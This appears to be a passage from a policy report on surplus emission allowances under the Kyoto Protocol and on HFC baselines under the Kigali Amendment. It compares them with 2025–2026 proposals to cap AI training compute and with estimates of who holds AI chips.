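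The scheme also had little outside supervision. A UN committee reviewed each project under the Track 2 procedure, but 97% of credits came through Track 1, which let the host state approve projects by its own rules. Private auditors checked the projects, but the project owners chose and paid them, and nobody penalised an auditor for poor work on Track 1.

Kollmuss and colleagues tested whether the credits represented real emission cuts. They drew a random sample of 60 of the roughly 650 registered projects, chosen to represent the different host states, project types and sizes. They used the available documents to judge whether each project would have happened without income from credits, looking at when work had started, whether the project was profitable without credits, what obstacles it had faced and whether similar projects were already common. They rated each owner's claim that the project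 depended on credits as plausible, questionable or not plausible.

The claims were not plausible for 43% of the projects, and these projects had received 73% of the credits. Another 12% of credits came from questionable cases. The ratings were subjective, as Kollmuss and colleagues acknowledge, and 60 projects is a small sample. But they also examined the six largest project types, which produced 84% of all credits, and reached a similar result, rating 80% of all credits as coming from project types of low or questionable quality. Of the six types, only projects that removed nitrous oxide from nitric acid production did well.

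Project owners' own figures are sometimes enough to discredit their claims. Ukraine registered 78 projects to prevent fires in heaps of coal waste, mostly by extracting the remaining coal, and 62 of them earned credits. The projects' figures together implied that they had produced about 30% of the country's coal. A Ukrainian official told the researchers that his agency "did not make a big issue of additionality", the rule that a project must cut emissions beyond what would have happened anyway.

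Russia registered 98 projects and issued 266 million credits, 31% of the world total. The economics ministry chose projects through tenders run by Sberbank, a state-owned bank, which also charged fees for issuing credits. The government at first capped the total at 300 million credits and each tender at 30 million, but later dropped both limits. In 2012, the last year of the commitment period, it approved 72 projects and issued 210 million credits.

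Projects that used gas from oil fields instead of burning it off received 44% of Russian credits, the largest share of any group. Most had started six to nine years before an auditor examined them, so the owners had evidently invested without being sure of receiving credits. The claimed savings also implied that without the projects, emissions from burning off gas would have risen well above any level since 1990. Three projects that destroyed industrial gases received another 20%. These probably did need the income from credits, because destroying the gases brought no other profit. In 2011, however, two of them dropped safeguards against inflated claims and received far too many credits.

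Russia's slow and unpredictable approval process may have made this worse. Companies that needed money from credits could not safely invest while they waited years for a decision, while those that would have invested anyway lost nothing by applying late.

A comparison of host states suggests that both the size of the surplus and the rules for projects affected credit quality. Germany expected no large surplus, and 97% of its credits came from high-quality project types. In Russia and Ukraine, which did expect one, more than 80% of credits raised serious concerns. Poland also expected a large surplus, at about 24% of its assigned amount, yet 70% of its credits came from high-quality types. Polish rules excluded projects that had already been carried out and anything that EU law required. As an EU member, Poland could also expect to use some of its surplus after 2012, so giving allowances away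 could have left it worse off.

The income from Russian credits was modest. Other Kyoto credits were trading near €3 in July 2012, according to a Reuters report that Point Carbon cites. At that price, the 210 million Russian credits issued in 2012 were worth about €630 million. The other 56 million would have added about €500 million at €9 each, the late-2011 allowance price plus the full 50% premium. The €1.1 billion total is probably too high, because prices kept falling. Spread over five years, it is close to the bottom of the 2004 forecast of $150 million to $2 billion a year, and most of it went to companies rather than the government.

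### Why Russia took no target after 2012

By September 2012 Russia had announced that it would not take a target for the second commitment period. Under the existing rules, only states with a target for that period could trade allowances in it, so Russia's surplus was already at risk of becoming worthless.

Other governments had argued for years about surplus allowances, and some wanted to cancel them. The climate conference in Doha at the end of 2012 settled the dispute with a compromise. According to Kollmuss and colleagues, states could carry over all their unused allowances, but could use them only if their emissions in the second period exceeded their new limit. States without a second-period target could not sell their surplus to states with one. A state whose new target was above its average emissions in 2008–2010 had to cancel the difference, so that no new surplus would build up.

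Ukraine, for example, had proposed a limit of 76% of its 1990 emissions when its actual emissions were about 42%. The new rule cut its allowances to the lower figure. According to the UNFCCC, Russia had promised under the climate convention to keep its 2020 emissions at or below 75% of the 1990 level, while its emissions in 2008–2010 were around two thirds of the 1990 level. If it had entered the second period with that target, it would also have lost the allowances between the two levels. Russia had already refused before the Doha rules were adopted, but the rules removed any reason to reconsider.

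Even with a target, Russia would have found few buyers for its allowances. Carbon Market Watch reported before the conference that the EU and Norway had said they would not use Kyoto allowances to meet their next targets. Point Carbon expected the states likely to take part to end the second period with 3.6 billion spare allowances of their own. It expected only Australia and New Zealand to be short, by about 0.6 billion together.

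In 2001 Victor and colleagues predicted that Russia and Ukraine would leave the Kyoto system when their surplus ran out and the income from it ended, unless other countries pressured them, for example with trade sanctions. They based this on studies finding that the Soviet Union and Russia complied with environmental treaties when compliance was strictly in their interest. In their highest-emission scenario, Russia could have left as early as 2011. In the middle scenario, the surplus would have lasted until 2040 if the limit had stayed at the 1990 level.

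Russia declined a new target almost as early as it could, with about a third of its allowances unused. Unlike Canada, it did not withdraw from the treaty. Its surplus was larger than ever, but it no longer earned income from the allowances because nobody wanted to buy them. The prediction was right about Russia's incentive but wrong about what would remove it.

Russia's refusal to take a second-period target is weak evidence that money had kept it in the protocol. Japan also declined a target, although it had been a buyer of allowances, and Canada withdrew when it faced a large shortage. All three may have objected to new limits that would not bind the United States or large developing countries. The EU also had less to offer Russia than in 2004, because Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012. But if Russia had been earning several billion euros a year from allowances, staying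 out would have cost it much more.

### What the surplus cost the climate

A spare allowance adds to emissions only if someone uses it instead of cutting emissions. Nearly all of Russia's surplus stayed in its registry, so it added much less than 5.7 billion tonnes to emissions.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that Joint Implementation raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Their estimate counts the credits that probably represented no real cut and assumes that buyers would otherwise have met their targets at home. If about four fifths of Russia's 266 million credits represented no real cut, Russia's share of the increase was about 210 million tonnes, or a tenth of its annual emissions. This is a rough upper estimate, since projects that exaggerated their cuts may still have reduced emissions somewhat.

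The estimate also assumes that the surplus would otherwise never have been used. If Russia could have used it later, a worthless credit would only have made the extra emissions happen earlier. The Doha rules make the assumption reasonable for Russia, and Kollmuss and colleagues calculate that over 91% of all the credits came from states that probably could not use their surplus.

It is less clear when the credits led buyers to pollute more. Companies in the EU system had used more than 560 million credits by April 2015, which Kollmuss and colleagues think weakened the system's target by about 400 million tonnes. But the system already had too many permits, and a company that handed in a credit could save one of its own permits for after 2012. Much of the extra pollution would therefore come years later, or not at all if the EU removed enough permits first.

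Direct sales by other states, about 450 million allowances by 2014, add to the total. If the Green Investment Schemes achieved nothing and the buyers would otherwise have cut emissions themselves, these sales raised emissions by the same amount. If the schemes paid for real projects, the effect was smaller. Russia's surplus did not cause any of this increase, although the allowances sold came from the same kind of lenient limits.

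Shishlov and colleagues examined whether the participating states would have met their combined limit without the surplus allowances, which they put at a total of 2.2 billion tonnes a year. They found that the states would still have been about 0.2 billion tonnes a year below the limit. By this measure the surplus did little harm, because on paper the other states could have complied without it. But they also found that the rules for counting forests and land made compliance easier by 0.4 billion tonnes a year. Without both the surplus and the help from these rules, the states would have been about 0.2 billion tonnes a year over the limit, before counting credits from projects in developing countries.

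This calculation compares the treaty with a slightly stricter version of itself. The estimated loss would be much larger if negotiators could have demanded real cuts from every state, but there is no way to know what Russia or any other state would have signed.

Carbon Market Watch warned that if states could carry over their whole surplus past 2012 without restriction, their 2020 pledges might bring no reduction in emissions compared with existing trends, even if Russia's share were excluded. The Doha rules prevented most of that. The largest figures in the debate are therefore estimates of a risk that governments mostly avoided, unlike the 600 million tonnes, which is an estimate of harm that probably occurred.

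Cheap credits also did damage not counted in these totals. Point Carbon reports that some traders blamed the flood of Russian and Ukrainian credits in 2012 for much of the collapse in the price of credits from developing countries. According to market participants, Ukrainian projects that captured landfill gas or cut nitrous oxide stopped being viable after the crash. Those projects were more likely to have made real emission cuts than the ones that replaced them.

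## Other states and treaties with generous baselines

Other states also had Kyoto limits far above their emissions. Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine had even larger surpluses than Russia for their size and ratified before it did. Australia had the second-highest limit in Annex B as a percentage of base-year emissions and did not ratify until 2007. A generous baseline made joining easier, but other factors decided whether and when a state joined. Three former Soviet states later turned down targets that would have left them no surplus. When a baseline period is still in the future, firms can raise their output to earn larger quotas, as Chinese refrigerant makers reportedly did from 2020 to 2022.

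### Seven states compared

The table compares Russia with six other states. The targets and base years come from the UNFCCC, and the ratification dates come from the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The surpluses for the other six states are calculated by dividing estimates from *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013), a briefing for Carbon Market Watch, by each state's assigned amount.

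| State | Target for 2008–2012 | Surplus as a share of assigned amount | Other inducements | Ratified | Target for 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 92% of 1989 | 49% | EU membership (2007) | March 2001 | Yes, jointly with the EU |
| Bulgaria | 92% of 1988 | 46% | EU membership (2007) | August 2002 | Yes, jointly with the EU |
| Hungary | 94% of 1985–87 | 37% | EU membership (2004) | August 2002 | Yes, jointly with the EU |
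| Poland | 94% of 1988 | 24% | EU membership (2004) | December 2002 | Yes, jointly with the EU |
| Ukraine | 100% of 1990 | 57% | None known | April 2004 | Proposed 76%, never accepted the amendment |
| Russia | 100% of 1990 | 34% | WTO terms, larger forest credit | November 2004 | No |
| Australia | 108% of 1990 | 5% | Land-clearing clause | December 2007 | Yes, 99.5% of 1990 |

The size of a state's surplus does not predict when it ratified. Romania had almost half its allowances to spare and was the first state with a target to ratify, in the same month that the United States gave up on the treaty. Ukraine had an even larger share to spare and took three years longer. Japan and the 15 older EU members had much tougher targets and ratified in 2002, so a state did not need a surplus to join.

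The four eastern European states had stricter percentage targets than Russia, but their base years made up for much of the difference. Under Article 3.5, transition economies that had already chosen another base year under the convention kept it for the Protocol. Poland and Bulgaria used 1988, Romania 1989 and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987, all before the collapse of central planning reduced industrial output. A target of 94% of an earlier year's emissions is looser than 100% of 1990 emissions if the earlier year's were more than 6.4% higher than in 1990. For a target of 92%, they must be more than 8.7% higher. This weakens the argument that Poland and Hungary accepted real cuts while Russia refused them. The European Commission's *Progress towards achieving the Kyoto objectives* (2012) projected that the twelve newest EU members would together emit 37.9% less than in their base years,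 a larger fall than Russia's.

All four governments also wanted to join the EU, which had made the treaty a central part of its climate policy. They would have had to adopt EU climate law on joining, and refusing to ratify would have lost them goodwill in the meantime. The surplus and the prospect of membership both favoured ratification, so we cannot separate their effects using these four cases.

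Ukraine is a better comparison for Russia. It had the same target and base year and a similar industrial collapse, and the EU had not offered it membership. But Ukraine's emissions did not count toward the 55% threshold, so it had little bargaining power because it could not hold up the treaty. It ratified a month before Russia got its WTO deal, apparently without receiving a concession. This suggests that a surplus and the hope of project income can be enough to get a state to ratify when it cannot demand more. If they were also enough for Russia, it may have used its power to block the treaty to win a concession from the EU for something it was willing to do anyway. But Ukraine took five years to ratify after signing in March 1999, so the surplus did not lead to quick ratification. Ratifying in April 2004 also committed it to little, because nobody knew whether the treaty would take effect.

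### Australia's land-clearing clause

Australia benefited from a base-year rule as well as a high percentage target. Kyoto base years normally leave out emissions from land-use change and forestry, but Article 3.7 makes an exception for states where these activities were a net source of emissions in 1990. Those states add their emissions from deforestation to the base year. When it ratified, Australia formally declared that it was eligible.

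The clause is valuable to a state that cleared a lot of land in 1990 and then cleared less. Suppose a state emitted 400 million tonnes from industry and 100 million from clearing in its base year. With a target of 108%, its limit is 540 million tonnes with the clause and 432 million without it. If clearing then stops, industrial emissions can grow by 35% before the state exceeds the higher limit.

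Australia had this clause from 1997 but did not ratify the protocol until December 2007, after a change of government. According to Zemo Partnership's *Australia signs up to Kyoto Protocol* (2007), ratification was the first act of the new prime minister, Kevin Rudd, and was largely symbolic because Australia was already likely to meet its target. An achievable target probably made the decision easier for Rudd, but it had not persuaded his predecessor.

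The clause mattered to Australia later. In a submission to the UNFCCC (2012), the Gillard government's conditions for taking a second-period target included keeping the clause and having access to the Kyoto trading schemes. Australia's new limit, 99.5% of the 1990 level, was consistent with its promise to cut emissions to 5% below the 2000 level by 2020, according to a footnote in the UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*.

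### When the Doha rule took the surplus away

The 2012 Doha conference is a rough test of what happens when a generous limit disappears. States proposed their own targets for 2013–2020, and the conference then adopted the rule that cancels any allowances above a state's average emissions in 2008–2010. Kollmuss's briefing lists the effect on each party in million tonnes a year.

| Party | Allowances under its own target | Average emissions, 2008–2010 | Share of allowances the rule cancels | Accepted the amendment |
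|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 706 | 390 | 45% | No |
| Belarus | 122 | 89 | 27% | No |
| Kazakhstan | 342 | 255 | 25% | No |
| Australia | 556 | 547 | 2% | 2016 |
| EU, counted as one party | 4,622 | 4,777 | None | 2017 |

When Ukraine submitted its target before the conference, it rejected any cancellation of "this legitimately acquired sovereign property" or any limit on its use. After the conference, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan indicated that they might not ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* lists no acceptance by any of the three. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

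Kollmuss expected the three states' emissions to rise, so the rule would have turned their combined surplus of 2.7 billion tonnes into a shortage of 0.8 billion. They would have lost the chance to sell allowances and would also have had to cut emissions or buy units. Their refusal therefore shows that they wanted a loose limit, but not whether they wanted it to earn income from sales or to avoid the cost of a strict one.

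Ukraine could have avoided the shortage by proposing a lower target. The Doha rules let a country use its old surplus only for emissions above its new target. Ukraine proposed a target of 706 million tonnes a year, but its expected emissions were 442 million, so it could not use its surplus. The rules also cancelled its new allowances above 390 million a year, leaving a gap of 52 million a year, or 417 million over eight years. With a target of 390 million, the whole gap would have counted as emissions above the target, and Ukraine could have covered it from the 2.6 billion allowances it had saved, without cutting emissions.

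Money alone does not explain why Ukraine held out for the higher figure. The EU, Japan, Australia and others had declared that they would not buy or use old surplus allowances, so the surplus had almost no market. In 2014 Ukraine offered not to sell its saved allowances abroad if it could use them itself. A UNFCCC review in 2016 found that Ukraine's calculation of its new assigned amount still did not follow the Doha rules. Ukraine may have cared about the principle, or about room for its economy to recover. From 2014 its government also had the more pressing concern of a war in the east.

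The EU's eastern members lost no allowances under the Doha rule because the EU declared that it would apply the rule to its members jointly, and western members' targets were below their recent emissions. Applied to each state separately, the rule would have cancelled about 40% of Romania's and Bulgaria's new allowances, 25% of Hungary's and 12% of Poland's. Even so, Poland blocked a common EU position on the surplus for three years. It was the last member state to accept the amendment, in September 2018, and declared that acceptance did not restrict its right to protect its entitlements under the climate treaties.

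### How much these cases can prove

A generous baseline does not always bring a state in, as Australia's case shows, and Japan's case shows that a state can join without one. A generous baseline may still make ratification more likely, but seven states are too few to estimate by how much. The four eastern European states count almost as one case because the EU made them all the same offer. Ukraine and Russia differ in more than bargaining power, and Ukraine's motives in 2004 are less well documented than Russia's.

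The Doha cases are somewhat stronger evidence because the rule changed for the same states. They suggest an effect on whether states remain in a treaty, not on whether they join. But the parties that refused were all former Soviet states outside the EU and may have shared other reasons for refusing. Russia had refused a new target before the rule existed.

### Baselines that lie in the future

Kyoto's base years had passed before the negotiators met, so a state could gain more allowances only by revising its records, as Russia did, and not by emitting more. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs are refrigerants that do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. The amendment based its baselines on past years for some states and future years for others.

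Developed countries use their average for 2011–2013 and had to start cutting in 2019. China and most other developing countries use 2020–2022, which was four to six years away when governments adopted the amendment. They had to freeze production and consumption in 2024, and must cut 10% by 2029 and 80% by 2045. The later base years gave poorer countries room to grow, but also gave producers time to prepare. More than 70% of the world's HFC production is in China, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies.

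Producers had a strong reason to sell as much as possible in 2020–2022. SMM's *Air conditioning start up in peak season*, an analysis by a Chinese market-data firm, explains that each company's market share in those years would determine its share of the later quotas. Suppose two companies each sell 100 tonnes a year. If one raises its sales to 150, its share goes from 50% to 60%. If the other does the same to catch up, both are back at 50%, but the national baseline is now 300 tonnes instead of 200, so the country can produce 50% more for years. An agreement that based chip quotas on future purchases would carry the same risk.

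Quotas are worth this effort because scarcity raises prices. In the brokerage report *制冷剂* ("Refrigerants"), Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024) put the average price of one refrigerant of the previous generation at about 22,000 yuan a tonne in 2024, up from 19,000 the year before, as its quota shrank.

Chinese companies acted on this incentive, according to reports published during and after the base years. *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (China Chemical Reporter, August 2020) listed 170,000 tonnes a year of new capacity that producers had added in 2019 for the three main HFCs, including 80,000 for R32, which is common in air conditioners. It also reported that some companies had built faster to be ready for the base years. According to Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, the main producers competed for sales from 2020 to 2022 with almost no regard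 for cost. An official at Juhua, one of these producers, told the newspaper that those years were the industry's least profitable ever, and people in the business described companies as losing money on every tonne for three years in a row.

These reports are good evidence of the motive, since companies rarely sell at a loss for three years without expecting something in return. They are weaker evidence of the scale, because most of them rely on the same companies and analysts, and low demand would have pushed prices down anyway. Companies also had an interest in telling investors that their losses were an investment in quotas.

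China's national figures do not show how much the race for quotas raised its baselines. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu 2023) gives a baseline of 1.852 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for production and 0.904 billion for domestic use. These are roughly 16% and 13% above the 2019 levels of about 1.6 billion and 0.8 billion. But part of the increase comes from the formula, which adds 65% of a country's older baseline for HCFCs, the refrigerants that HFCs are replacing. Some growth would also have happened without the race.

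Whatever the cause, China has a surplus resembling Kyoto's. In 2023 it used HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 85% of its baseline, according to Cooling Post, a trade news site. Its consumption could rise by about 17% before reaching the limit. The 10% cut due by 2029 will lower the limit to about 814 million tonnes, still more than China used in 2023. VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total* quotes Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, as saying that the baseline calculation "allows too much room for growth".

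From 1 January 2022, two years before the amendment required a freeze, the Chinese government limited the race by banning new production capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. By then two of the three base years were over, and companies could still run their existing plants.

China formally accepted the amendment in June 2021, halfway through the base years. The generous terms probably made that easier, but China had other reasons to accept. The Montreal Protocol's fund helps developing countries pay for switching to other chemicals, and China had been a party to the treaty since 1991.

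### When states choose their own allowances

Producers in China could influence their quotas only by producing more, whereas states in Kyoto could simply ask for a higher number. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) models states that choose their own allowances knowing they can trade them afterwards. It finds that trading usually leads states that care more about the environment to choose fewer allowances, but states that care less may choose more, which can cancel out the reduction.

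A small example with two states shows why. Without any climate policy, each would emit 100 million tonnes. Each tonne emitted anywhere does $30 of damage to the concerned state and $10 to the unconcerned one. In the state where cuts are cheaper, the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $0.50 for every million tonnes already cut, and in the other state by $1.

Without trading, each state cuts emissions until cutting the last tonne costs as much as the damage it avoids at home. If cuts are cheap in the concerned state, it cuts 60 million tonnes and gives itself 40 million allowances. The unconcerned state cuts 10 million tonnes and gives itself 90 million allowances.

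With trading, the unconcerned state can sell an extra allowance for $20, the price at which this market settles, while the extra tonne does it only $10 of damage. It keeps adding allowances until one more would cut its revenue from the others it sells by $10, which cancels the gain. It stops at 110 million, 10 million more than it would emit with no climate policy. The concerned state responds by choosing only 30 million and buys the other 30 million it needs.

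The table also shows the opposite case, where cuts are cheap in the unconcerned state. Costs include damage, cuts and payments for allowances.

| | Cheap cuts in the concerned state: no trading | With trading | Cheap cuts in the unconcerned state: no trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned state's allowances (million) | 40 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Unconcerned state's allowances (million) | 90 | 110 | 80 | 90 |
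| Total emissions (million tonnes) | 130 | 140 | 150 | 140 |
| Cost to the concerned state | $4.80 billion | $5.20 billion | $4.95 billion | $5.00 billion |
| Cost to the unconcerned state | $1.35 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.60 billion | $1.20 billion |

In both cases the unconcerned state takes more allowances once it can sell them. Total emissions rise in one case and fall in the other, depending on where cuts are cheap. The concerned state loses from trading in both cases, even when emissions fall, because it pays for allowances that the other state created to sell. It would vote against trading if it could. Helm likewise found that states may not approve trading if they all have to agree.

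Bargaining over the total would do much better than either outcome. *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices* (D'Amato and Valentini, 2011) extended the model to states that set their allowances cooperatively. In the example, two states acting together would count the full $40 of damage from each tonne and emit only 80 million tonnes.

Under Kyoto, as in the model, each state chose its own emissions limit. But Russia and Ukraine had reason to ask for higher limits even without trading, and the limit Russia chose accounts for only a small part of its surplus. Russia's industry was also wasteful, so it could cut emissions cheaply, which puts it closer to the case where trading lowers emissions.

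The targets that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan proposed for 2013–2020 fit the model better. All three knew the trading rules by then, and Ukraine asked for 60% more allowances than it was expected to need, Belarus for 21% more and Kazakhstan for 17% more. A government that only wanted protection against unexpected growth might have asked for some margin, but 60% is hard to explain that way. The model assumes that no state can reject another's number, but at Doha the other governments rejected these by adopting the cancellation rule. The three states then stayed out of the 2013–2020 commitment period.

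## Proposals to limit AI compute and who holds compute now

Most proposals of 2025 and 2026 for international limits on AI compute would apply the same ceiling to every training run, the computation that produces an AI model, and would give no state a quota. A few would also cap the total quantity of chips or computing and divide it, mostly among companies. None of the main proposals gives states allowances in proportion to their past use, although one scenario would come close if its growth limit applied to each country separately. The available chip counts would be a poor basis for such allowances, because roughly a million chips have no known owner, nearly as many as the 1.1 million or so, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that are attributed to China.

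### Why some researchers want limits

Researchers who propose limits fear that companies will build AI systems smarter than people at every intellectual task before anyone knows how to control them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that a halt would also reduce misuse and the risk of war. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of this danger. Better algorithms and more compute both drive AI progress, but compute is easier to limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations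 can be counted. Limits by one country alone would not work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### One ceiling for every training run

Their draft agreement measures training in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that AI chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which other states could join.

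A ceiling on the size of each training run is like a Kyoto Protocol that limited the size of each power station instead of each country's emissions. A state could carry out any number of permitted runs, and a state with many chips could keep using them, under inspection, to run AI models. The equal ceiling would still affect states unequally. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI, because American companies were closest to exceeding the ceiling.

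The draft bans new training but preserves access to current AI applications. People could therefore keep using models that nobody could legally train again, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the compute needed for the most advanced models at close to 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the draft's limit.

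This exemption works much like grandfathering for models, since companies that trained large systems early could keep an advantage that latecomers could not legally match. The advantage would be smaller where developers had released their models for anyone to download, as in both examples above. The exemption would also reward companies for finishing large models before the ban began, much as refrigerant makers gained by raising output in their baseline years.

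Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four specify thresholds and four deal with verification and leave the numbers open. Those with thresholds are Scher and colleagues' draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Koopmanschap co-wrote both the comparison and the "pause button" plan.

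The last column of the table is a rough calculation. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption, so real training would take longer or need more chips.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | H100s that could reach the banned level in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 |
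| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified | 1,000 |
| Miotti and others | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 |

Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. Miotti's limit is 10¹⁹ operations a second, the speed of about 10,000 H100s. A run at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The table's figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10²⁵ FLOP, is only their example of an initial ceiling, and they want a panel of experts to revise it regularly.

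A compute ceiling would need to be revised because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed ceiling would allow more powerful models every year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the ceiling when a model matched earlier results with less compute.

Lower limits are harder to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A hundred H100s would fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container, and on the assumptions above they could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in four months. Inspectors could enforce that limit only if they already knew where nearly all the chips were.

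### Caps on total compute

A cap on the compute used in each training run still allows total compute to grow. Of the eight proposals compared, only Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan and Scher and colleagues' draft include caps on chip production.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how such quotas might work. Countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each set production quotas for their own manufacturers, under an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. Governments could adjust the quotas for risk, demand, geopolitical stability or existing stocks. The plan is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on expected legitimate need, and on OPEC members' coordination of their oil output. Neither model settles how to divide the total between countries,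 and the plan offers no formula for doing so.

These quotas would go to the countries that make chips, which are often not the ones that use them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore add quotas for buyers. An international body would classify buyers and decide which of them could receive chips and how many.

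Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose licensing the chips themselves. Each chip would be licensed for a limited number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down sharply until an authority issued a new licence. If every advanced chip were licensed, the sum of these limits would cap total compute. They present licensing as a way to stop large training runs and do not say how a world total should be shared out.

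#### Free allowances for companies

Bornstein and Bedi apply emissions trading to AI more directly, but they aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They would limit the power that companies use to run AI models for customers, and exempt training because they think a general cap would harm research. Companies above a certain size would get free allowances each year, which they could trade or save. Free allowances are meant to discourage companies from moving to countries without the scheme.

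Their formula for each company is:

allowances = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

The adjustment factor is normally 1. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing, so both receive 100 allowances. If one needs only 80 units of power, it can sell 20 allowances, while the other, if it needs 125, must buy 25 or cut its computing to 80.

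They also describe grandfathering, which would multiply a company's historical use by a factor that shrinks over time. They prefer the benchmark because it gives companies a stronger incentive to invest in efficient technology and because policymakers favour it.

The paper includes a proof that companies would compute less under the scheme than without it. The proof treats each company's allowance as a fixed number. Every operation then costs the company its running cost, *a*, plus the price, *b*, of the allowance it could have sold. But the formula gives a company more allowances when it computes more. If *B* is the benchmark and *E* is the company's own power per operation, putting the formula into the same model changes the cost of an extra operation to:

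*a* − *b* × (*B*/*E* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, an operation costs 2 under a fixed allowance. Under the formula, it costs 1 for a company exactly at the benchmark, the same as with no scheme. It costs 0.75 for a company that uses 20% less power than the benchmark, so that company would compute more than it does now. The scheme rewards efficiency but does not cap total computing. Basing the formula on an average of earlier years, as the EU does in its emissions trading system, would only delay the reward for computing more.

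#### Permits for the highest bidder

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the firmest cap. In this 2026 scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen and colleagues present this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) quote its main provisions in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how much compute and how many robots they produce. Companies would buy permits at auction and could trade them, and the state would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

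Unlike grandfathering, an auction passes the value of scarce permits to the public, at least in countries that sell them. Growiec and colleagues compare the plan to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, though ownership of the machines would remain concentrated. They think the plan would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy permits before building anything.

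Auctioning permits to companies does not determine how many permits each country may sell. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the plan, write that nations would cap growth at one doubling a year. If this limit applied to the whole world, countries would still have to negotiate their shares. If it applied to each country separately, each country's share would depend on its starting stock. After three years of doubling, a country that began with 15 million chips would have 120 million, and one that began with 1 million would have 8 million. The ratio would still be 15 to 1, but the gap would have grown from 14 million chips to 112 million.

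### National allowances based on past use

None of the main proposals gives states compute allowances based on their past use, as Kyoto did with emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of the policies in the eight proposals includes no national quotas for compute use. The literature is growing quickly, so someone may have suggested the idea elsewhere.

Two proposals partly resemble Kyoto's method of basing countries' allowances on their emissions in a fixed past period. Bornstein and Bedi would base allowances on a company's own computing, which could mean its recent use, but the allowances would go to companies and the reference period would move forward each year. Plan A would preserve countries' existing shares only if the growth limit applied to each country separately. Scher and colleagues' draft also rewards past use by exempting existing models. A company could keep running those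 models, but the exemption would give it no right to train another.

### Who holds AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, of who owns the world's advanced AI chips:

| Owner | Chips | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI identified | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
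| China | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| World | 20.2 million | 100% |

This count does not sort companies by nationality, so it gives no total for the United States. If all the identified companies were American, the American share would be at least 78%.

China's share is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 3.36 million chips in the middle row, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If that million were all in China, its share would be about 10.5% instead of 5.5%.

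A count of chips may also misstate computing power, because some chips are much faster than others. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, so China's share of computing power could be lower than its share of chips. But Ansari points out that the export rules alone do not detect chips that reach restricted buyers through third countries, or stop those buyers from renting computing power from cloud companies.

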